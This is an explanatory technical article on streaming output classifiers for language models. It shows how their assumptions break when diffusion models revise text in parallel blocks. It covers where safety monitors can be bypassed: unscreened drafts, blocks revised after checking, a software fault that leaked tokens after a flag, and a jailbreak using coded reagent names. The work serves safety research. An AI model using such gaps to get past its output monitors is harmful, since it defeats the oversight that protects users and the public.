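# Output moderation and streaming classifiers for language models that write text in parallel

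## How does a model write text in parallel, and where does an output filter sit?

Output moderation means checking a language model's text for material that breaks a content policy, such as bomb-making instructions or a threat against a named person, before or while the text reaches the reader. A second program usually does the checking. If the program flags an answer, the service withholds the answer, cuts it short or replaces it with a refusal. Engineers built most of these filters for models that write from left to right and never revise, so a filter can follow slightly behind the writing and stop it partway. Diffusion language models instead work on a whole stretch of text at once, and any word in it may change until the stretch is complete. Several such models are on the market or free to download in late 2026, and what a filter can do with them depends on how they generate text.

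### One token per pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of a couple of hundred thousand entries. An autoregressive model writes one token after another, and each depends on the finished text before it. Given "The ferry leaves the", the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "harbour", adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. A prefix is all the text from the start up to a given point, and in an autoregressive model every prefix is finished text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the model therefore cannot go back to correct an early error, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

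So an answer of 600 tokens takes 600 runs of the whole network, or forward passes. Little of the time in each pass goes to arithmetic. For every token, the chip has to fetch from memory the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), each weight is used only once per fetch, and the arithmetic units sit idle between fetches. The cache also grows with every token. Long chains of reasoning can extend a single request from about a thousand tokens to a hundred thousand or more. At that length, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the resources used to generate text go almost entirely to moving data.

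Measurements support this, though not completely. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) counted about 13 gigabytes of memory traffic per token for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has seven billion weights and is small by current standards. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, could move that much in just under 4 milliseconds at its rated speed, but the pass took nearly 15 milliseconds. Part of the difference is the time the host computer needs to launch each small piece of work on the chip. When Chen removed most of that overhead, the H100 ran about 1.26 times as fast. On the much slower L4 chip, memory traffic alone explained about four fifths of the delay.

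A busy service can reduce the problem by batching, which runs many users' requests through the same pass so that the weights are loaded once for all of them. Batching raises the machine's total output but does not make any one user's answer appear sooner. Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) reports that this method yields three to six tokens per pass. With speculative decoding, the text still grows from left to right, and tokens that pass the check do not change afterward.

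### Starting from noise

Engineers train a diffusion model by corrupting a random share of the tokens in real text and having the model predict the originals. To generate text, they run the model several times, starting from a sequence in which every token is corrupted. In each run, called a denoising step, the model predicts tokens for many positions at once. A procedure called the sampler then keeps some of the predictions and corrupts the other positions again before the next step.

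The corruption, or noise, comes in two main kinds. Masking replaces a token with a blank. Random replacement, which the literature calls uniform diffusion, swaps the token for one picked at random from the vocabulary. The invented example below shows both for a model answering a question about how to reach an island. Each word counts as one token, and the full stop is left out.

| | Masked tokens | Random tokens |
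|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | copper under seven Monday tray of lamp |
| After step 1 | The ▢ ▢ the ▢ at ▢ | The seven grape the lamp at oblique |
| After step 2 | The ▢ leaves the ▢ at nine | The train leaves the Monday at nine |
| After step 3 | The ▢ leaves the harbour at nine | The train leaves the harbour at nine |
| After step 4 | The ferry leaves the harbour at nine | The ferry leaves the harbour at nine |

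With masks, the sampler keeps the predictions to which the model gives the highest probability and blanks out the others, so the easy words appear first and the gaps around them fill in later. With random tokens, every position always holds a word, and the model predicts all seven afresh at each step. In step 2, "train" was the most probable word to go with "leaves" and "nine". Once "harbour" had appeared, "ferry" became more probable and replaced "train" in step 4.

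A block's text is a draft until the last denoising step. The draft after step 3 in the right-hand column is a fluent but false English sentence, and nothing in its wording shows that it is unfinished. A filter that treated it as the answer would classify a sentence the user never receives.

If the sampler had kept "train" in step 2, the simplest form of masked diffusion would have been stuck with it. In what *RES* (2026) calls monotone samplers, a position keeps its token once the sampler has filled it. Because the errors matter, developers have since added ways to change filled positions. Kuleshov and colleagues describe remasking, which blanks out a few filled positions so that the model can fill them again, and further training that teaches a model to overwrite its own earlier choices. Other models mix masks and random tokens, according to the survey of earlier work in *Blurring the Block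 Boundaries* (2026). A visible word in a model labelled "masked" may therefore still change. A token is final once the decoder can no longer change it, and when that happens depends on the decoder's rules as well as on the noise.

The model needs several steps because it chooses each token independently of the others in the same step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where the model combined half of "she sells" with half of "they sell". A later step can fix the mismatch if the sampler allows revision. More steps generally improve the text but take longer.

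A third kind of noise alters the numerical vectors that represent tokens, not the tokens themselves. Sander Dieleman writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that research on it nearly stopped after 2023 and has recently revived. The large released models that Kuleshov and colleagues survey all corrupt the tokens.

### Why long answers come in blocks

Basic diffusion models need the length of the text to be set before they start, but nobody knows beforehand how long an answer will be. The usual solution is to generate the answer from left to right in fixed-length blocks. The model denoises all positions within a block at once, and from one block to the next it behaves like an autoregressive model with very large tokens.

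DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, which its developers call canvases. The model first reads the prompt into its key-value cache. It then fills a block with random tokens and refines them in about 12 denoising steps on average and at most 48. One more pass then adds the finished block to the cache, after which its tokens cannot change. The next block starts from new random tokens, with everything before it as fixed context. The model continues this way until it produces a marker that ends its turn.

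Writing in blocks also lets the model benefit from a cache again. It stores its results for a finished block once and reuses them for every later block. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole growing answer at each step.

A 600-token answer fills two blocks of 256 tokens and part of a third. At 12 denoising steps per block, the model needs 36 steps, plus two passes to store the first two blocks. That makes 38 passes, where an autoregressive model needs 600. Each pass is heavier because it computes 256 positions instead of one, but the extra work is arithmetic, and the chip has spare capacity for that.

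Block length varies between models. Kuleshov and colleagues list 32 tokens for the LLaDA family and 16 for Nvidia's Nemotron diffusion models. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* and two other recent methods also loosen the boundaries by starting to denoise the next block before the current one is complete, so two neighbouring blocks can be unfinished at the same time.

### The models in use

Inception, a company that specialises in diffusion language models, released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Its website announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, describes the model as more than forty times larger than the first Mercury and just as fast, at over 1,000 tokens per second. Customers can use it through Inception's API or resellers such as OpenRouter. The announcement doesn't specify the kind of noise or the block length.

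*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) introduced Google's model of the same name to developers on 10 June 2026. The model uses random tokens, and its weights are open, so anyone may download, run and modify it. Google made it by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and it can still write one token at a time with only a modest loss of quality. This is convenient for research on filters, because the same weights can produce text both in parallel and sequentially.

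The LLaDA 2 series, which also has open weights, uses masking and adds ways to revise the text. LLaDA 2.1 Flash has 100 billion parameters, about four times as many as DiffusionGemma.

### The filter's place in the chain

A typical service first runs the user's prompt through an input check, which may reject it. If the prompt passes, the model generates an answer, an output check examines it, and whatever the check allows goes to the user. Operators run the output check even when the input check is good, because an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer and attackers work hard to make prompts look innocent. Switching from autoregressive to diffusion models doesn't affect the input check, because the prompt is complete before the model starts to answer.

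A guard is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that checks whether text breaks the policy. Guard latency is the time a guard takes to return one verdict. Operators can put an output check in three places.

The simplest place for an output filter is at the end of generation, where it judges the complete response once. The user has to wait for that judgment before seeing any text, unless the service shows the text as it is generated and retracts it if the filter rejects it. By then, the user may have already read it.

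A streaming classifier is a guard that judges text while the model is still generating it. With an autoregressive model, it judges successive prefixes and can stop a 600-token answer after the first 40 tokens. With a diffusion model, the text arrives in larger pieces. Inception sends Mercury's output to customers in blocks, which it describes as chunks of refined text. In block screening, an operator holds back each finished block until the guard has judged it, so the user waits for the first words at least as long as the guard takes to run once. Inception's interface also has an optional mode that sends intermediate versions, so a customer's web page can show the noise resolving into an answer. In this mode, drafts are sent before any check on the finished text has run.

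The last place a filter can sit is inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its text. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway, but they need access to the activations, which an API does not ordinarily provide. Anyone can fit a probe to DiffusionGemma, but in practice only Inception can fit one to Mercury 3.

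### Counting a filter's mistakes

A guard can fail by flagging a harmless answer, which is a false alarm, or by letting a harmful one through, which is a miss. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. It flags 60 answers, and 40 of those are harmful. The other 20 are false alarms, or 2.1% of the 950 harmless answers. The guard lets through 10 of the 50 harmful answers, a miss rate of 20%.

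Researchers often fold the two kinds of error into one figure, F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of flagged answers that deserved it (40 of 60, or 0.67), with recall, the share of harmful answers that the guard caught (40 of 50, or 0.80):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is useful for comparing guards on the same test set but can mislead otherwise, because it depends on how common harmful answers are. If the same guard, with the same error rates, checks 10,000 answers of which 50 are harmful, it still catches 40 but now raises about 209 false alarms, and its F1 falls to about 0.27. Harmful answers are similarly rarer in ordinary traffic than in most test sets. An operator can also trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold at which the guard raises a flag, so a single F1 score describes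 only one setting.

F1 also doesn't measure timing. A guard that flags a harmful answer at its last token scores the same as one that flags it at the tenth. If the service streams its text, a flag at the last token comes after the user has read nearly all of the answer.

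## What do streaming classifiers assume about the text they read?

A guard that can stop an answer partway has to judge unfinished text. Rerunning a guard trained on complete answers each time the text grows a little takes a lot of compute and doesn't work very well.

The extra compute comes from rereading. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team simulated the method by giving their full-text guard the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. A 600-token answer then takes 19 readings totaling about 6,100 tokens, ten times its length. The total grows with the square of the answer's length.

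Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights to classify complete answers, then ran it on growing prefixes of the test answers. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, fell from 92.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The model still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless ones.

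The makeup of the data suggests why. Nearly all the harmful answers (12,677 of 12,837) respond to harmful prompts, but so do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers, many of them presumably refusals. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have a macro F1 of 78.3 on this data, and its precision and recall on both classes would be within a point of the model's. This may be a coincidence, but the model seems to have classified answers mostly by topic when given only their beginnings.

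Designers therefore train streaming classifiers on partial text, and this forces them to decide what label a partial text should have.

### Labels for half an answer

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". The words contain no instructions, but a reader can guess that instructions come next. Whether a guard flags this text depends largely on the labels in its training data.

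Anthropic's approach is to give every prefix the label of the complete answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The output classifier reads each answer token by token and learns to predict, at every token, whether the whole answer is harmful:

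loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ over all prefixes of BCE(label of the whole answer, prediction from this prefix)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label. The next-token term stabilises training by continuing to train the classifier on ordinary language modelling, and λ sets the term's weight.

Kavumba and colleagues object that this method labels openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful answer begins with them. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because harmless answers begin with the same words. A classifier that minimises this loss should predict, for each prefix, the share of answers with that beginning that are harmful. For "The", that is roughly the share of harmful answers in the whole training set.

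Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard estimates much the same quantity directly. For a given prefix, four language models each write four continuations. Qwen's full-text guard scores the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the prefix's label. StreamGuard's labels are less noisy because it learns from 16 outcomes per prefix, while Anthropic's classifier learns from one per training answer, but generating the extra text takes more compute. The labels are attached to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so they can also train guards built on other models.

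The Qwen Team instead want the label to change at the exact token where the answer becomes unsafe or controversial. Their guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a Qwen3 language model with two small classification heads on its last layer, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The answer head labels each token "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and gives a category of harm. To find where the label should change in the training data, the team generate continuations from every prefix of an answer. A token becomes a candidate if their full-text guard labels at least 85% of the continuations from that point unsafe or controversial. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, then reads only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what follows, and must also classify it as already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests is the boundary. Everything before it is labelled safe, and everything from it onward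 takes the label of the whole answer. The larger model would probably not classify "To build a bomb, first you must" as unsafe, so those tokens would stay labelled safe.

Li and colleagues label individual words. They tried comparing the probabilities that an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model gave each token, and asking a strong language model to mark the harmful words, but neither method produced sensible labels. So they had a language model judge each sentence, then marked every content word (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) in a harmful sentence as harmful, leaving out function words such as "of". The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 prompts with answers, and about a third of the words in a harmful answer are marked. The method is crude, since an ordinary noun in a harmful sentence gets the same mark as the name of a poison. Their guard, the Streaming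 Content Monitor, partly makes up for this in training. A second head judges the complete answer, and a penalty keeps the two heads consistent, so that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. They remove the second head before deployment.

PGuard reads activations from several layers of the generating model instead of running a separate language model, and combines them using weights that vary from token to token. In *PGuard* (2026), Alibaba's AAIG group trained it on answers divided into segments, each with its own labels. They used only positions near the end of a segment, where the model has already processed the passage. Two versions also carry a memory from one token to the next. The EMA version keeps short and long running averages of the activations, and the GRU version uses a small recurrent network.

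*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) moved Anthropic's system partly in the same direction. Attackers had got past the older output classifier, which never saw the prompt, by having the model refer to reagents as "food flavorings". The new exchange classifier reads the prompt and then the answer, in batches of tokens as the model writes them. To reduce the compute this takes, a linear probe on the generating model's activations runs first. The probe still learns from whole-exchange labels, but its loss function concentrates on the tokens that matter most, so it can rate an opening as harmless when only later text makes it harmful. Training also averages the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which prevents one odd token from getting an answer flagged.

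NExT-Guard does without labels for partial text. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, reason that a guard trained on complete answers must gather evidence of harm as it reads, so the evidence should be visible in its activations before it reaches the end. They pass the activations of Qwen's full-text guard through a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits them into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they record its highest value in each of a set of safe and unsafe texts and compute

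s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) ÷ (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

They keep the roughly 32 features with the highest s. A token's risk score is the sum of its values on those features, each multiplied by that feature's s.

### When the guard stops the answer

A score at each token still has to become a decision, and the rules for this differ more than one might expect.

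| Guard | It stops the answer when |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | the score at any one token passes a threshold |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | the probe flags the exchange and a stronger classifier then agrees |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | it rates two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial |
| StreamGuard | it rates two tokens in a row unsafe |
| Streaming Content Monitor | it has flagged k tokens anywhere in the answer, with k between 1 and 10 |
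| PGuard | the score for any category of harm passes that category's threshold |
| NExT-Guard | the risk score of one token passes a threshold |

A classifier that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more unsafe text. When Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a similar setting. Its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, as in the table, and its loose mode counts it as safe.

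A service cannot take back its decision to cut off an answer, so only the highest score so far matters. Sharma and colleagues adapted their training to this stopping rule and found that the classifier performed better when its prediction for each prefix was the highest score up to that point.

PGuard can also reduce computation by scoring the text only at intervals. In the accuracy tests it computed a score every ten tokens, but it still updated its memory with every token.

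### How accurate they are

In the Qwen Team's own tests, the streaming versions of Qwen3Guard scored about two F1 points lower than the full-text versions. Averaged over seven English test sets of model answers, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored between 79.2 and 81.8, and the full-text versions between 82.0 and 83.9. The team also had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence in 86% of them.

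The eight-billion-weight StreamGuard averaged 81.9 over six test sets of answers, slightly better than the 80.4 of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size in strict mode. Qwen's four-billion version scored 81.0, however, so part of the gap comes from the larger Qwen model scoring below the smaller one. On the 813 marked answers, Kavumba and colleagues report that StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, against 89.9% and 7.9% for the Qwen guard. "On time" here means at any point up to the end of the marked sentence, and every answer in the set is unsafe, so a guard that flagged the first word of everything would score 100%. XSTest checks for such over-flagging by including harmless answers full of alarming words. On that set, the two guards raised false alarms at nearly the same rate, 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen's.

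The Streaming Content Monitor has the highest scores, with a macro F1 of 95.6 to 97.9 depending on its size. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. But it was tested on a held-out tenth of FineHarm, which was labeled by the same process as the training data, and other researchers have not reproduced scores like these on other datasets.

In its developers' tests, PGuard attached to a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 86.0 over eight sets of answers, three points above Qwen3Guard-Stream and just below Qwen's full-text guard, at 86.6. This version also raised far more false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Stream, flagging 4.4% of the answers in two sets of harmless but sensitive material, compared with 0.45%.

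Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 over three sets of answers, more than seven points above the best of the other streaming guards they tried. Three of the guards appear in more than one of these comparisons, so we can check how far their scores carry over from one to another.

| Guard | Developers' own result | PGuard developers' test (eight sets) | NExT-Guard developers' test (three sets) |
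|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 81.1 (seven sets) | 83.0 | 75.7 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.5 (macro F1, FineHarm) | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| NExT-Guard | 84.3 (three sets) | 63.4 | 84.3 |

Scores don't carry over well from one paper to another. NExT-Guard scored 21 points lower in PGuard's tests than in Fang and colleagues' tests, partly because PGuard's developers ran it on the plain Qwen3 model instead of a guard model and had to choose the threshold themselves. Test sets with the same name can also differ between papers. On SafeRLHF, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 64.6 in its own report, 61.7 in Fang and colleagues' tests and 93.0 in PGuard's, so the groups must have drawn different samples or read the labels differently. NExT-Guard's lead in Fang and colleagues' tests comes mostly from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no other streaming guard scored above 64. Of the other two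 sets, it was about three points behind the best Qwen guard on one and level with it on the other. A gap of a point or two between guards from different papers therefore means very little.

Anthropic measures success against attackers instead of F1. Sharma and colleagues trained input and output classifiers on a chemical-weapons constitution. The protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The input classifier did some of the blocking, so the 95% doesn't measure the streaming classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions as detailed as the unprotected model's.

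All this evidence comes from text written by adding each new token at the end. Fang and colleagues define a streaming safeguard as one that works "during autoregressive generation". The guards assume several properties of this kind of text, and most of these assumptions are unstated.

### The text will not change

Each guard judges a prefix and assumes the reader will get that same text. This is true with an autoregressive model, but with a diffusion model it fails for any text that isn't final. In the ferry example, a guard that read the draft after step 3 would have approved "train", but the reader would have got "ferry".

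Some of the designs also remember their judgments, which makes a later change harder to handle. The Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens, and the count can only go up. If the decoder overwrites a flagged word, the count stays one too high for the rest of the answer unless the guard goes back to the point before the change. The running maximum in Constitutional Classifiers has the same defect. In the EMA version of PGuard, each new average mixes the current activation h into the old average m:

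new m = α × h + (1 − α) × old m

An overwritten token therefore keeps some influence, which is multiplied by 1 − α with each further token and never quite reaches zero. The GRU version also carries its state forward.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and NExT-Guard have stopping rules that check only one or two tokens at a time. But the classifiers compute each token's score from activations that depend on everything before it, so a change early in the text can still alter every later score.

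### The guard reads each token once

Streaming guards are practical to run because they don't reprocess text they have already read. Like the generating model, a guard such as Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps a key-value cache and adds one token to it at a time. The Qwen Team found that the guard's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer. Sharma and colleagues also store intermediate activations to avoid reprocessing, and the exchange classifier depends on a cached prompt.

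Each cached result depends only on the tokens before it. If token 40 of an answer changes, the results for tokens 1 to 39 are still valid, but the guard has to recompute everything from token 40 onward. Revising text can therefore cause the same rereading problem as adding to it. A guard that read every draft of a 256-token block in full, over DiffusionGemma's average of 12 denoising steps, would process 3,072 tokens, while a guard that waited for the finished block would process 256.

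PGuard and Anthropic's probe depend on the assumption differently, because they reuse the generating model's activations. An autoregressive model computes the activations for token 40 once, in the same pass that predicts token 41, and PGuard uses them to score the text up to token 40. A diffusion model computes activations for position 40 at every denoising step, with different surrounding tokens each time. A probe could use any of these activations, but its designer would have to choose which and train the probe accordingly.

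### Verdicts come in text order

A streaming guard that reaches token 100 without stopping has in effect approved tokens 1 to 99, so the service can send them to the reader. Li and colleagues point out that the guard can check one token while the model writes the next, which keeps the reader only one token behind.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels depend on this order because every token after the boundary counts as unsafe. The other text-reading guards were also trained on unbroken prefixes. A masked diffusion model leaves gaps while it works, as in the ferry example's "The ▢ leaves the ▢ at nine". A left-to-right guard can either judge only the text before the first gap, here a single word, or read across the gaps and judge a kind of text that was not in its training data.

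Finished blocks have no gaps, but they complicate how researchers measure timing. PGuard's developers report that 86.3% of the unsafe answers it caught were flagged within the first 10% of their tokens. For an autoregressive model, this means that the reader saw very little. But if 256 tokens become final together, the position of a flag, whether on the fifth token or the 250th, no longer shows how much the reader has seen, which depends on when the service releases the block.

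### What follows is still unwritten

StreamGuard relies on this assumption most openly, because it is designed to estimate the harm in text that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's classifiers also predict the outcome of the whole answer from its beginning, and the Qwen Team use continuations to find their boundary. The Streaming Content Monitor trains on complete answers so that it can make predictions about them later.

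*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors a streaming guard can make because it cannot see ahead. It may stop an answer at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose" although the passage is about preventing overdoses. It may also miss harm that innocent-looking words conceal until later. The paper proposes a second check for when the streaming guard flags a token. A version of the same model with extra training writes a short prediction of what the rest will say, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

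Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the protected model, on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4% of the harmless cases, while FreoStream, built on the same guard, blocked 7.2%. Without the prediction step, FreoStream's rate rose to 28.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from predicting the text to come.

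Left-to-right reading clearly causes false alarms in these tests, but it is harder to tell whether it also causes missed harm. FreoStream let through 12.5% of the attacks, compared with 17.2% for the original guard, but the improvement came from a change in how the researchers trained the streaming guard and remained when they removed the prediction step. Qwen's full-text guard of the same size received both the prompt and the finished answer and still let through 30.3% of the attacks, though it blocked only 17.1% of the harmless cases.

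Fang and colleagues marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop well before it. They attribute the early stops to keywords. But stopping early in a harmful answer may also be a correct prediction that harm is coming, so the harmless cases in FreoStream's tests are better evidence of the problem.

A block decoder gives a guard some of the later text that a streaming classifier lacks. If "overdose" is the fiftieth token of a finished DiffusionGemma block, the next 206 tokens are already there, and the guard can use them to tell whether the passage is about prevention. It would have to wait until the end of the block to decide, whereas all the stopping rules in the table can trigger partway through. Forecasting then matters mainly at the end of a block, for predicting what the next block will contain.

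### Stopping prevents the rest

Normally, when a guard stops an answer, the reader doesn't see the rest and the model doesn't have to generate it. Li and colleagues calculate the saving by assuming that stops are equally likely at every position. A stopped answer of T tokens then takes (T + 1) ÷ 2 passes on average, instead of the T passes it takes when the guard waits for the end. For 600 tokens, this is about 300 passes. The saving applies only to stopped answers, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

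All the designs limit what the reader sees by stopping the output, so the stop has to work in the service as well as in the classifier. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the whole deployed system, not only the classifier.

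With block generation, a stop can prevent later blocks but not the rest of the current one. Suppose that harm begins at token 40 of a 600-token answer and the guard flags it at once. An autoregressive model has used about 40 of its 600 passes. DiffusionGemma has already written all 256 tokens of the first block, using 12 of the 36 denoising steps that the whole answer would need. A stop at this point prevents the second and third blocks, but the service has to withhold or delete the remaining 216 tokens of the first. If the answer fits into one block, the model has finished it before the guard has any final text to read, so a stop saves no computation.

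## When does a token become final in a parallel decoder?

A diffusion model's sampler determines when its tokens become final, and the main open models follow three different rules. LLaDA never changes a token that its sampler has kept. LLaDA 2.1 may overwrite kept tokens until the block is complete. DiffusionGemma may change any token in the block through the last denoising step, after which they are all final.

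Papers on these models often use "commit" both for the sampler accepting a token at one denoising step and for the decoder adding a finished block to the fixed context. A DiffusionGemma token is final only when its whole block is finished, no matter how early the sampler accepted it.

### LLaDA: a kept token stays

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its sampler fills in blanks as in the masked version of the ferry example. A noise level t, which falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps, determines how many predictions the sampler keeps at each step. To move from t to a lower level s, the sampler blanks out a fraction s/t of the predictions. With 256 positions and eight steps, the first move is from 1 to 7/8, so the sampler blanks out 224 of the 256 predictions and keeps 32. The second move,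 from 7/8 to 6/8, blanks out 192 of the 224 new predictions and keeps another 32. After eight steps there are no blanks left.

In standard LLaDA, a token is final at the step where the sampler keeps it, which may be long before its neighbours exist. The sampler also "remasks" tokens, meaning it turns them back into blanks, but not ones it has already kept. According to *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026), it remasks only some of the newly predicted tokens.

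According to *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026), some decoders for masked models keep every prediction whose probability passes a threshold at each step, rather than a fixed number of tokens, so they decode high-confidence passages faster. The finality rule is the same as for decoders that keep a fixed number.

Changing the sampler can change when a token becomes final, even if the model stays the same. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested LLaDA with a sampler that revises filled positions. For answers of 32 tokens, the standard sampler first filled 28 positions. Over the next 32 steps, the new sampler repeatedly blanked out the least certain tokens (one per step on an arithmetic puzzle, four on a question-answering test) and filled the same number of positions again. Any filled token could change until these steps were over. The standard sampler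 then filled the remaining positions. An operator therefore has to check the decoding settings as well as the model's name to know when LLaDA's text is final.

### LLaDA 2.1: kept tokens can be replaced

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, built editing into both the training and the decoder. At each step the model computes the most probable token for every position, including the positions already filled. Two thresholds then decide what happens:

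- If the position is blank, the decoder fills it when the probability of the top token is above τ_mask.
- If the position holds a different token, the decoder replaces that token when the probability of the top one is above τ_edit.

Otherwise the position keeps its current token. In the ferry example, suppose τ_edit is 0.9 and the draft reads "The train leaves the harbour at nine". If the model now gives "ferry" a probability of 0.95 at the second position, "ferry" replaces "train". If the probability were 0.85, "train" would stay and might appear in the final answer.

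Because later edits can fix wrong tokens, the decoder can use a low τ_mask and fill positions sooner with lower-confidence tokens. Bie and colleagues offer this as a Speedy Mode, alongside a Quality Mode with stricter thresholds. On the 100-billion-parameter model, Speedy Mode produced 5.9 tokens per pass with an average benchmark score of 72.3, compared with 3.6 tokens and 73.5 for Quality Mode. Speedy Mode presumably also leaves more wrong tokens in the draft for later steps to correct, though Bie and colleagues don't count them.

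LLaDA 2.1 may still change a block after filling its last blank, because the decoder then runs extra editing steps. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* reports that when the 16-billion-parameter version, LLaDA 2.1 mini, solved programming problems, 39% of the steps on the first block came after the block was full. A filter that waited only for the blanks to be filled would read text that the decoder was still revising.

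Normally the block becomes final once these steps end. However, in an optional mode called Multiple Block Editing, the decoder revises earlier blocks in light of newer ones. Bie and colleagues found that this mode improved scores, especially on reasoning and code, but slowed decoding modestly. An operator who screens text block by block would have to turn this mode off or hold back every block that the decoder can still revise.

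### DiffusionGemma: nothing is final until the block is

DiffusionGemma's sampler decides what to keep by entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about a position. If the model gives the tokens in its vocabulary probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

A position where one token has a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0. The entropy is about 0.008 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and 0.69 if the two are equally likely.

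Each denoising step then runs as follows.

1. The model reads the block in both directions, together with the fixed text before it and a condensed version of its own predictions from the previous step. It computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at all 256 positions.
2. The sampler sharpens these probabilities, so that likely tokens become likelier still. The sharpening gets stronger from step to step.
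3. It checks whether to stop. It stops if the mean entropy over the block is no more than 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the step before. The block's final text is then the most probable token at each position.
4. Otherwise it draws a token for every position at random, according to the sharpened probabilities, and ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest. It accepts them in that order until their total entropy passes a budget of 0.1.
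5. It fills every other position with a new random token, and the next step begins.

Suppose five positions are left, with entropies of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.9. The first three add up to 0.061, which is within the budget. The fourth brings the total to 0.121, and the sampler accepts it too, because its rule includes the position that exceeds the budget. The fifth gets a random token. Because of this rule, the sampler always accepts at least one position, however high the entropies are.

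The budget is meant to limit mismatches like "she sell". When positions have almost no entropy, their tokens are unlikely to conflict, so a small total entropy keeps the risk low.

Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) write in *One Block Ahead* that acceptance "binds for one step only". At the next step, the model predicts all 256 positions again and the sampler ranks them again. An accepted token may stay the same, be replaced by a different one, or fall outside the budget and become random noise again.

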